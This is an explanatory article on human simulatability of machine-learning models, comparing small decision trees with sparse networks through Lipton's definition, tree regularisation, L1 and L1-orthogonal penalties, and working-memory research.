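# Human simulatability as a test of explanations: stepping through a decision tree and a sparse network

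## Simulatability, decision trees and sparse networks

Simulatability is the extent to which a person can take an input to a machine-learning model and work through all of the model's calculations to its output in reasonable time. It is one of several properties researchers may mean when they call a model interpretable. The usual examples are small decision trees, which consist of yes-or-no questions and which people can simulate, and large neural networks, which people cannot simulate because each output takes thousands to billions of multiplications. Sparse networks, in which most of the multipliers are zero, fall between the two. How easy they are to simulate compared with small trees depends on the people as much as on the models.

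### Lipton's definition

The standard definition of simulatability comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Lipton complained that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several meanings. Some of them concern transparency, or how the model works. A person might understand the model as a whole (simulatability), each of its parts (decomposability) or the algorithm that trained it (algorithmic transparency). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

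Lipton suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation behind a single prediction, because the two can differ greatly. A tree in which every route from top to bottom has ten questions can hold 1,023 questions, yet each prediction uses only ten of them. Timing a person on one input therefore measures something about the computation for that prediction but very little about the model's total size. The amount of computation can also vary between inputs to the same tree. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree in which one input reaches its output at a depth of five and another at a depth of ten.

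Lipton called the word "reasonable" subjective, but argued that human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. On this view, therefore, no class of model is interpretable by nature. Lipton warned that a deep tree, an overlong list of rules and a model with very many inputs "could all be considered less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) kept this sentence. Lipton ran no experiment to support the claim and did not specify the depth at which a tree becomes less transparent than a network.

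### Neighbouring tasks

People can often predict a model's output without working through its calculations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a looser definition of simulatability, which requires only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. They showed undergraduates 16 examples with a neural network's predictions, took the examples away, and asked for the network's output on new cases. Before seeing any explanation, the students were right about 70% of the time. Hase and Bansal had balanced the cases so that someone who always gave the true answer would agree with the network only half the time, so the students had learned something about how the network behaved, without carrying out any of its calculations.

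Language models that stand in for people in such tests can score well in the same way. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a classification task and the class names, without examples or explanations. Agreement with the model under study still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the task directly. A high score for predicting outputs is therefore weak evidence of simulatability in Lipton's sense.

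A list of the features that mattered is also not enough to simulate a model. A doctor who learns that age and heart rate had the most influence on a prediction still cannot reproduce the output without knowing the thresholds and how the model combined the two numbers. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) make this point about feature lists in general in *Beyond Sparsity*, and *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) makes it about feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input's contribution.

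Slack and colleagues treat simulating a model as separate from answering a "what if" question about how the output would change if an input changed. They give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer has to run the model's calculation to check that the score is correct, but has to know how the model behaves near the client's record to argue that a small change in the record would have altered the score. A person can answer a "what if" question by running the whole model again or by taking a shortcut, such as noticing that the changed input has a tiny weight. The shortcut is useful knowledge about the model, but a test of simulation time should not count it as a simulation.

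### A decision tree with three questions

Suppose a hospital uses this tree to decide whether a nurse should call a doctor:

1. Is the patient's heart rate above 110? If no, the output is "no call". If yes, go to question 2.
2. Is the temperature above 38.5 °C? If yes, the output is "call". If no, go to question 3.
3. Is the patient over 75? If yes, the output is "call". If no, it is "no call".

For a patient with a heart rate of 120, a temperature of 37.9 °C and an age of 80, the answers are yes, no, yes, and the output is "call". The path length, which is the number of questions answered for an input, is three. For a patient with a heart rate of 90, the path length is one, and the nurse doesn't need to look up temperature or age. If 60 patients in 100 stop after one question, 25 after two and 15 after three, the average path length is 1.55, although the tree's size is the same for every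 patient.

Every question here compares one feature with a threshold, so the only arithmetic is deciding which of two numbers is larger. For features that are not numbers, such as blood type, a question checks a category instead (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026).

### Network units and layers

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the products to get a weighted sum. It then adds a constant, called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

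Slack and colleagues turned small networks into worksheets for people to fill in, and one of these shows the arithmetic well. The inputs are a = −85 and b = −17, and the first layer has three units:

- Unit f: (−85 × −2.42) + (−17 × 0) + 0.84 = 206.54. The output is 206.54.
- Unit g: (−85 × −0.21) + (−17 × 0.05) − 0.58 = 16.42. The output is 16.42.
- Unit h: (−85 × 1.32) + (−17 × 0.06) + 0.31 = −112.91. The output is 0.

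A layer is a set of units that work on the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The second layer of the worksheet has three units, each with its own weights for the first layer's outputs, 206.54, 16.42 and 0, so the person has to write these numbers down or remember them. The totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06. The activation function turns all three into zero, so the last unit's total is just its bias, −4.78. A different activation function converts that total to a number between 0 and 1, about 0.009, and because this is below 0.5 the answer is "No". The worksheet for this two-input network has 18 multiplications.

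*Editable XAI* (2026) describes a way to convert a decision tree into a network that gives the same output for every input. In the network, a pair of units represents the two outcomes of each question, and further units check whether all the answers along a route hold together. A person would have to follow quite different steps to simulate the tree and the network. Simulatability is therefore a property of the written-out procedure, and two models that behave identically can differ in it.

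### L1 and L2 penalties

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. To keep the weights small or few, the person who trains the network can add a penalty:

total cost = loss + λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) controls how much the penalty counts toward the cost. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the cost. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, so it adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …).

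An example with one weight shows the difference. Let the loss be ½(w − a)², with a positive, so that the best weight without a penalty is a.

- With L2, the slope of the total cost is (w − a) + 2λw. It is zero at w = a / (1 + 2λ), which is smaller than a but never zero.
- With L1, the slope for positive w is (w − a) + λ. If a is larger than λ, the best weight is a − λ. If a is λ or less, the cost rises on both sides of zero, and the best weight is exactly 0.

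With a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the L2 penalty leaves a weight of 0.15 and the L1 penalty reduces the weight to zero. The L2 penalty's pull towards zero is 2λw, which shrinks with the weight. Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *L2 and L1 penalties* that the slope of this penalty is zero at zero, so it cannot move the best weight there. The L1 penalty's pull stays at λ until the weight reaches zero.

In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) limited the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to get linear models in which some coefficients are exactly zero, and presented these models as interpretable for that reason. Ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, always keeps every predictor, as Zou and Hastie point out. In *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016) explain that ordinary gradient training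 with an L1 penalty generally needs a final step to produce exact zeros in a network. In one experiment, they set every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to zero.

### Few weights, few units, few inputs

"Sparse" can mean that a network has few nonzero weights, few units or few input features. Each kind of sparsity removes different steps for a person computing the output by hand. A zero weight saves one multiplication. Removing a unit saves a weighted sum, an activation function and a number to carry forward. Removing an input feature saves one lookup and every multiplication that uses that feature.

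An L1 penalty acts on weights one at a time, and a unit drops out only if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights happen to reach zero. Scardapane and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) under an L1 penalty and counted what was left, averaging over repeated runs:

| Dataset | Zero weights, layer by layer | Hidden units left | Input features left |
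|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults | 51%, 64%, 61%, 43% | 67.3 of 110 | 47.9 of 48 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91%, 98%, 94%, 44% | 243.2 of 800 | 658.2 of 784 |
| Forest cover | 19%, 48%, 61%, 34% | 91.3 of 120 | 53.0 of 54 |

On the motor data, more than half the weights in the first layer went to zero, but a person would still have to read almost every input. The worksheet network is a smaller example. Five of its 18 weights appear as zero, and one of its six hidden units has only zeros as incoming weights, so a reader could cross that unit out, but the network still uses both inputs.

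Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went much further than L1 penalties do by training small language models under a direct limit on the number of nonzero weights, down to about one in a thousand. The circuit, or part of the network, that handles a given simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string in code with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Yet Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Much of that time went to removing superfluous nodes and testing descriptions, so it doesn't measure how long simulation would take, but it does suggest that a short list of connections can take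 a long time to understand. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many single nonzero weights in such models have a readable meaning. In Lipton's terms this is decomposability, and a model could have a lot of it and still take far too long to step through.

### Three levels of evaluation

How would anyone find out which models people can simulate? Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the possible tests into three levels:

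- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, for instance doctors who diagnose patients with the model's help.
- **Human-grounded:** people, who need not be experts, do a simplified task. One example is forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation (which may be the model itself) and has to give the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim list counterfactual simulation, where the person says what would have to change to get a different output, as a separate task.
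- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. The researcher computes some formal measure, such as the number of nonzero weights, and treats it as a proxy for interpretability.

They consider computed measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or penalty. Researchers often skip that step. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) included a human study of some kind. A keyword search will miss some studies, but it would have to miss a great many for such studies to be common.

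Capping depth is a sensible way to compare one tree with another, but it doesn't help compare a tree with a network, because a path of three questions and a set of 13 nonzero weights have no common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise the same difficulty about models that are sparse in different things. Wu and colleagues trained networks to resemble small trees and called them easier for people to simulate than networks with an L1 penalty, but they based the comparison on a computed path length. Simulation time, the time a person takes to work out a model's output for one input by following its steps, looks like a better common scale, since Lipton's definition already mentions time. But there is no agreed way to measure simulatability with people, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). That paper's survey measured the share of correct answers,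 and an earlier study it cites measured the distance between a person's estimate and the model's output. Neither measured time, and a person's time would count as simulation time only if their answer were correct.

Which is easier for a person with limited working memory to step through, a small decision tree or a sparse network? Would timing people show which is easier?

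## How tree regularisation was compared with an L1 penalty

Wu and colleagues trained deep networks to be easy for small decision trees to imitate, a method they called tree regularisation. The abstract of *Beyond Sparsity* describes the resulting models as "easier for humans to simulate than simpler L1 or L2 penalties". Wu and colleagues based this claim on the average number of questions a decision tree needs to imitate each network, and took a lower number to mean easier simulation.

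### Average path length as a penalty

An L1 penalty depends only on the sizes of the weights, whereas the tree penalty depends on how the network responds to its inputs. Calculating it for a network with weights W takes three steps:

1. Run the network on N training inputs x₁, …, x_N and turn each output into a yes or a no.
2. Fit a decision tree to these inputs and answers, so that the tree reproduces the network's answers rather than the true ones. This is the proxy tree. Then prune it, which means removing an end point wherever this lowers the error on separate data.
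3. Count the questions on each input's path through the proxy tree and take the mean.

The result is the average path length, Ω(W):

Ω(W) = (1/N) × [PathLength(tree, x₁) + … + PathLength(tree, x_N)]

total cost = loss + λ × Ω(W)

Suppose a network's proxy tree is the three-question hospital tree, whose average path length was 1.55. The penalty then adds 1.55λ to the training objective. If a change in the weights raised the average path length to 4, the penalty would rise by 2.45λ, so the change would lower the objective only if it reduced the loss by more than 2.45λ.

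Wu and colleagues penalise average path length rather than the total number of nodes (questions and end points) because a person simulating a tree works through only the questions on one path. If a tree needs two questions for 95 inputs in 100 and twelve for the other five, which are unusual, its average path length is only 2.5. A node count would include the whole long branch, so penalising it might steer training away from an accurate tree that is easy to use in most cases. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) later tried node count as a penalty in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. It gave worse results, and as they raised λ, the networks tended to jump from accurate with long paths to inaccurate with short ones.

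Wu and colleagues write that average path length is the exact number of true-or-false calculations needed for an average prediction, "assuming the model is a decision tree". This holds for the proxy tree but not for the network, which is not a decision tree.

### A second network to estimate the penalty

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. A tiny change in one weight usually alters none of the network's yes-or-no answers, so the proxy tree stays the same and the slope of Ω is zero. When an answer does flip, the tree can change abruptly. Neither case gives a slope that shows which way to move the weight.

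Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, the surrogate. Its input is the full list of the main network's weights, and its output, Ω̂(W), is an estimate of the average path length. To train it, they collected J lists of weights W₁, …, W_J, computed the true path length for each, and chose the surrogate's own parameters ξ to minimise

Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the estimates, and the second is an L2 penalty on the surrogate. Because the surrogate is a network, its output can be differentiated with respect to every weight of the main network, so gradient descent can minimise the loss plus λΩ̂(W).

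The main difficulty was a shortage of examples for training the surrogate. Each training step of the network gives only one list of weights, which can have thousands of entries. Wu and colleagues added randomly drawn weights and weights from separate training runs, and dropped examples from early in training, when the network behaved differently. They also kept the surrogate small, at 25 hidden units. A surrogate with 100 units predicted path lengths very well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse.

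### Results on synthetic, medical and speech data

Most of the networks in *Beyond Sparsity* consist of gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU network reads a sequence one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Updating each number in the state takes three weighted sums over the current inputs and the previous state. The proxy trees are much simpler, and every question in them is about the features recorded at one time step.

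Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The first sequence task used 100 synthetic sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. Seven features came from a process that moves at random among five hidden states, and seven were noise. The correct answer was "yes" only if the process was in its first state and the first feature was on. Tree-regularised networks reached an AUC near 0.9 with proxy trees whose average path length was 10. Networks with an L1 or L2 penalty reached the same AUC only when their proxy trees had average path lengths over 25.

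With a strong enough penalty, the proxy tree for this task shrinks to three questions. It gives "yes" if the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Its average path length, calculated from the number of inputs at each end point, is 1.63. Wu and colleagues note that the tree's logic agrees with the rule behind the labels, but it agrees only partly. Under the probabilities used to generate the data, the fourth feature is on only half the time when the process is in its first state, so the tree gives "no" for about half of the inputs whose correct label is "yes".

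The sepsis data covered 11,786 patients, with 35 measurements an hour. The HIV data covered 53,236 patients, with 40 features for every interval of four to six months. The speech task was to detect stop consonants such as "b" and "g" from 26 acoustic features. The AUC gains below are relative to networks with L1 or L2 penalties whose proxy trees had similar path lengths.

| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
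|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 |
| HIV, low CD4 cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, poor adherence to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 |

Despite these gains, the networks predicted less well as their proxy trees got shorter. The sepsis networks predicted five outcomes, each with its own proxy tree. With no penalty, a network of 100 units had an AUC of 0.88 for predicting mechanical ventilation, and the average path lengths of its five trees added up to 94. At λ = 2,000, the AUC was 0.83 and the total was 48. At λ = 5,000, the AUC was 0.68 and the total was 26, or about five questions per outcome.

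Wu and colleagues also reported fidelity, the share of test inputs on which a proxy tree and its network give the same prediction. For tree-regularised networks, it ranged from 0.81 for death in hospital among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other outcomes. At 0.81, a person who follows the tree correctly gets a different answer from the network's in about one case in five, which limits how much they can learn about the network from the tree. Some of the disagreement may come from the network's state, which carries information from earlier time steps that the tree lacks.

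### Four objects in the comparison

The comparison involves two networks and two trees, and the word "model" can refer to any of them.

| Object | What a person would do to simulate it | What Wu and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-regularised network | Weighted sums for every unit at every time step | AUC |
| Its proxy tree | Answer the questions on one path | Average path length, fidelity |
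| L1 network | Weighted sums, skipping any zero weights | AUC |
| Its proxy tree | Answer the questions on one path | Average path length |

Each point in their graphs shows a network's AUC and the path length of that network's proxy tree. An AUC of 0.9 at a path length of 10 is therefore the network's score, not the score a person would get by following a tree with ten questions on a typical path. In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues plotted the proxy trees' AUC for one critical-care outcome. The trees performed much like their networks under strong tree regularisation but were less faithful under weak regularisation. This suggests that the difference in AUC between tree and network is small for the shortest trees, at least for that outcome.

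The comparison of ease was between the two networks' proxy trees. Nobody stepped through the calculations of either network. By Lipton's definition, tree regularisation doesn't make the network itself any easier to simulate. The sepsis network has 41,400 parameters (weights and biases) at every strength of the penalty, and a person would still need the same formulas to calculate its exact output. An L1 penalty can at least remove some of the multiplications.

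There is a good case for comparing the proxies when the networks are large and recurrent. A sepsis record averages 15 hours, and no one will work through 15 time steps of a 100-unit GRU network by hand, even if an L1 penalty has removed most of its weights. A clinician could realistically simulate only the proxy tree, so it makes sense to ask which training method produces the smaller one. Wu and colleagues framed their research question this way, asking for deep models that "compact, human-simulatable models" can approximate. The case is much weaker for a sparse network with two inputs and 13 nonzero weights, which a person can step through directly without a proxy.

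*Beyond Sparsity* also doesn't report fidelity figures for the L1 proxy trees. This omission probably doesn't make tree regularisation look better than it is, because if the L1 trees were less faithful than the others, more faithful ones would presumably have needed even longer paths.

### Were the L1 networks sparse?

The comparison is evidence about sparse networks only if the L1 penalty made the networks sparse. Wu and colleagues first demonstrated tree regularisation on a toy task, where an ordinary network with three hidden layers had to separate points above a parabola from points below it. They state that the L1 penalty acted on all the weights in that network. For the GRU networks, they write that each penalty "can be applied to the output node"; in the 2021 version, this becomes "is applied".

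The phrase is clear for tree regularisation, because the proxy tree imitates the output node's predictions. For L1 it has two readings. If the penalty acted only on the weights leading into the output, it covered about 500 of the sepsis network's 41,400 parameters, one for each pairing of the 100 units with the five outcomes. The weights that update the state would not have been penalised, and nearly all of the network would have stayed dense. Even a unit whose output weights all reached zero would influence the other units through the state, so a person could not skip it.

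The general training formula supports the broader reading, since its penalty applies to all the parameters. But exact zeros generally require a final step like the one Scardapane and colleagues used. Neither *Beyond Sparsity* nor the 2021 paper describes such a step or reports how many weights in an L1 network were zero. On either reading, the L1 networks in the graphs may have had few zeros or none, so the results can't show how hard a sparse network is to simulate.

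### Weighted sums and long proxy trees

An easy calculation can also have a high average path length. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it divides the inputs along lines parallel to the axes. A weighted sum divides them along a slanted line, and the tree has to approximate that line with a staircase.

Suppose a model outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. A person can simulate it with one addition and one comparison. A tree could use three questions to find which of eight equal strips x₁ falls in, then compare x₂ with a threshold chosen for that strip. This tree has a path length of four, and its output still differs from the model's on about 3% of evenly spread inputs.

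The supplement to *Beyond Sparsity* contains an example of the same effect. For the speech task, Wu and colleagues included logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum and converts it into a probability. The model has one weight for each of the 26 features, plus a bias, and its proxy tree has an average path length of 23.5. One of the tree-regularised GRU networks has 23,100 parameters, but its proxy tree has an average path length of 22.7, so by this measure it is slightly easier to simulate than the logistic regression.

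Average path length can even be zero for a model that still requires a lot of calculation. Wu and colleagues also trained hybrids of a GRU network and a hidden Markov model, which tracks the probability of each of several hidden states through a sequence. They fitted the proxy tree only to the GRU part. One hybrid for the speech task has an average path length of zero and an AUC of 0.91 because its predictions come entirely from the hidden Markov model. A person would still have to update the probabilities of 25 hidden states at every time step to get the output.

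Average path length is still a reasonable measure for its original purpose. It can be used to compare one proxy tree with another, and it correctly identifies networks that a short tree can imitate. But it doesn't measure the effort of simulating a model that isn't a tree.

### How many questions can a person follow?

Wu and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Sparsity* that the proxy trees of their tree-regularised networks were small enough to simulate by hand, and gave a path length of 25 or less as the criterion. They cited no experiment for this number. In 2021, Wu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a tree with an average path length of up to 10 "may be simulable", while one beyond 20 would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person to understand. On the speech data, they could reduce the average path length only from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and they acknowledged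 that a tree of that size was still not interpretable.

The stricter limit changes how much of the earlier comparison matters for people. The sepsis gains, at path lengths of 2 to 10, fall within it. The gains on HIV adherence and speech are almost all at path lengths around or above 20, where by the 2021 standard a person would struggle with both trees. An AUC gain there may be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't give anyone a model they can simulate. On the synthetic task, the stricter limit favours tree regularisation, since 10 questions are just within it and 25 are well outside. Both limits are the researchers' judgement, though, and the 2021 paper contains no more timing of people than the first did.

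The human evidence in both papers consists of clinicians' comments. A sepsis specialist told Wu and colleagues that the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were about measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was more puzzling because it assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. For HIV, clinical collaborators confirmed that viral load at the start of treatment and the number of earlier treatments were useful predictors of poor adherence.

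These comments are good evidence that an expert can read a tree and notice something odd in it. However, a specialist could be good at checking whether a tree's questions make medical sense without ever using a patient's record to work out the output. The 2021 paper comes closest to a simulation test when it remarks that an HIV physician "was able to simulate the model's logic". It does not give the number of cases he tried, his answers or his times, and he did not attempt the same task with an L1 network.

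### One tree for each region

A single tree that has to cover every input may be either too long to follow or too inaccurate to trust. To avoid this, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, divided the inputs into regions that experts already use, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure. Each region gets its own proxy tree, and the penalty is the average path length of the worst region:

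Ω_regional(W) = max(Ω₁(W), …, Ω_R(W))

They chose the maximum because a sum lets training reduce the simplest regions to a single constant answer while the hard regions stay complicated. In practice they used a smoother version that penalises several of the most complicated regions at once. Average fidelity across six datasets was 89%. Some of the trees were very short. For patients with the most severe organ failure, the tree for mechanical ventilation had only one question, about a level-of-consciousness score.

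An intensive-care specialist said that the regions let him connect the network to his own categories of patients. He asked for the effect of oxygen to appear higher in one tree, and noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar. An HIV specialist compared two trees for one high-risk region, the proxy tree from regional tree regularisation and a tree trained directly on that region's data. He preferred the proxy tree because it contained more genetic information about the virus. Because his preference was about medical content, it is weak evidence of which tree is quicker to follow.

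The regional experiments add no evidence on sparse networks, because their baselines include an L2 penalty on the weights but no L1 penalty. "L1 regional tree regularization" in the graphs refers to the sum of the regional path lengths. In *Beyond Sparsity*, seven of ten training runs on the synthetic task had ended with exactly the same proxy tree. In the regional work, however, Wu and colleagues reported that the surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often found different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". Adding more artificial examples for the surrogate cut its mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015, and fixing the random choices in tree fitting cut it from 0.116 to 0.024.

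### L1 with an orthogonality term

The cost and instability of the surrogate led to a simpler proposal. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, looked for a penalty on the weights themselves that would still lead to small proxy trees. They combined an L1 penalty on every layer with a second term:

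penalty = λ₁ × Σ ‖W_l‖₁ + λ_orth × Σ ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

Here W_l is the matrix of weights for layer l, with one column for each unit, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The L1 term pushes each column towards having only a few nonzero weights. A unit in the first layer with only one nonzero weight responds to one input feature, so its boundary is parallel to an axis and a tree can copy it with one question.

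The orthogonality term penalises units that duplicate one another. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs. If the units' columns in W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit uses a different input, WᵀW equals I, and the term is zero. If both columns are (1, 0), the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are 1 instead of 0, and the term is 2. Training therefore favours networks with few connections that still cover many features.

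Schaaf and colleagues tested the combined penalty on the parabola task and seven public datasets with 150 to 100,000 examples. On the public datasets, it gave the best balance of AUC and average path length. Its advantage over L1 alone was small on some, such as the iris and breast cancer datasets, and much larger on others, including the mushroom and *Titanic* passenger datasets. It did poorly on the parabola task, where only tree regularisation produced accurate networks with short proxy trees. That task has just two features, so the orthogonality term has little to spread the units across.

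This work includes fidelity figures for networks with an ordinary L1 penalty, which *Beyond Sparsity* does not. On the seven datasets with scores for both penalties, proxy trees had a fidelity of 0.87 to 0.99 for L1 networks and 0.90 to 0.99 for networks with the combined penalty. A tree can therefore imitate an L1 network quite faithfully on small tabular datasets, but whether it needs a long path to do so depends on the data.

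The new penalty needs no surrogate, which made training far quicker:

| Dataset | Combined penalty | Tree regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 42.7 seconds | 2,841.6 seconds |
| Iris flowers | 0.6 seconds | 17.8 seconds |
| Breast cancer | 6.4 seconds | 471.5 seconds |

Tree regularisation took roughly 30 to 70 times as long. Wu and colleagues reported a much smaller difference on the speech data, where one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with tree regularisation and 2,116 with an L2 penalty. The main networks in Schaaf and colleagues' tests were much quicker to train, so the surrogate probably accounted for a larger share of the total time. Schaaf and colleagues also had trouble getting tree regularisation to shorten the paths at all, and obtained results for only the three datasets in the table. This is consistent with the sensitivity to settings found in the regional work.

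In Schaaf and colleagues' work on the mushroom data, one proxy tree had a single question, whether the mushroom was odourless, and another had an average path length of 6.1. They judged the longer tree more comprehensible because it showed which combinations of features led to a prediction. The tree with one question is surely easier to simulate, so a person could simulate a tree quickly and still learn little about the network. Their comparison, like that of Wu and colleagues, rests on computed measures, and they left user studies to future work.

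### Trees as part of the model

With both tree regularisation and the L1-orthogonal penalty, the tree that a person reads only approximates the network that makes the predictions. More recent methods avoid this by putting the tree into the model itself. CPS Research Group's *DTSemNet*, the code for a 2024 conference paper, encodes a decision tree as a network that can be converted back into the tree. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the tree directly, without a surrogate to estimate path lengths or a proxy whose fidelity must be checked. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use the layers of an image-recognition network to extract features and a tree to make the decision from them. A person can follow the tree's calculation exactly, but a network still produces the features it starts from.

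In both cases the trees are oblique, meaning a question can compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. A question for the hospital might be whether 0.4 × heart rate + 2 × temperature is above 125. For the patient with a heart rate of 120 and a temperature of 37.9 °C, the sum is 48 + 75.8 = 123.8, so the answer is no. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán keep the number of features in each question small, but a path of three questions with four features each still takes 12 multiplications. A person simulating such a tree has to compute weighted sums as well as follow branches, but path length measures only the branches.

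## Working-memory limits in tasks with many steps

A person working through weighted sums also has to keep numbers in working memory, the limited store in which people hold and change information while doing a task. To add 79 and 86, for example, a person might add 9 and 6, keep the 15 in mind while adding 70 and 80, and then combine the two results. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, use this sum to distinguish storage, such as keeping the 15 in mind, from processing, such as adding 9 and 6. A person simulating a model has to do both, and psychologists have measured the limits on each in different ways.

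### How many chunks?

The best-known estimate of the storage limit is about seven chunks, from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). A chunk is a group of items that a person holds as one unit. Someone who knows binary numbers can read the nine digits 101 100 001 as 5, 4, 1 and has only three chunks to remember. Miller called this recoding. He measured a different limit in bits of information. Listeners who had to identify tones managed about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell roughly six tones apart.

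Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven partly as a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. Cowan suggested that this limit applies to the focus of attention, while other stores that work without attention may instead lose their contents over time. If so, a person could briefly keep more than four numbers available. Morra, Patella and Muscella tested in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) whether viewing time explains why one theory puts capacity at four units and another at seven. In one visual task, people's average capacity was the same after long and brief presentations, so viewing time can't explain the difference there.

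Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch argued in 1974 that working memory is more than a single store. As Halford and colleagues explain, holding items for a short time doesn't necessarily interfere with thinking about something else. Baddeley's later version of the theory has a phonological loop for words and digits, a visuospatial scratchpad for images, and a central executive that does the processing. On this account, silently repeating a number while looking at a diagram should be easier than repeating it while reading other numbers aloud.

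Researchers also disagree about what the limit consists of. One view is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one item well. The rival view is that people divide a continuous resource among all the items, so every extra item makes the others less precise. A person trying to remember too many numbers would forget some of them completely on the slot view, but would remember all of them roughly on the resource view. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists several more accounts, such as interference between overlapping memories, and reports little consensus.

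For someone stepping through a model, remembering which number goes with which name may matter more than remembering the numbers themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and then tested them on one word from each list. People made more errors with longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been in it. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one that assumes all-or-none memory and one that assumes memories of varying strength. He concluded that longer lists impair memory for bindings, the temporary links between each word and its place, but not memory for the words themselves.

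Chunking helps people get around the limit, but they lose some detail. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as one step. Halford and colleagues point out that merging several variables into one makes some of the relations between them inaccessible. A nurse who remembers a heart rate of 120 and a temperature of 37.9 °C as "unwell" has only one thing to remember, but can't say whether the temperature was above 38.5 °C. Expertise gives people more ready-made chunks, but it probably helps much less with a list of network weights, because a number like −2.42 rarely belongs to any pattern the person already knows.

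### Variables that a person must consider together

Halford and colleagues proposed a different measure for the processing limit: the number of variables a person has to relate to one another at the same time, which they call relational complexity. Their example is choosing a restaurant:

- If the choice depends only on money, the person relates two variables, money and restaurant.
- If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when there is plenty of money, the person relates three.
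- If hunger makes the person spend more, except when they are really poor, they relate four.

They suggest that people can process about one four-variable relation at a time, and call this a soft limit.

On this theory, the load of a task is the load of its most complex step when the person uses the least demanding strategy available. The number of steps doesn't affect the load. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but the demand at any one time is low.

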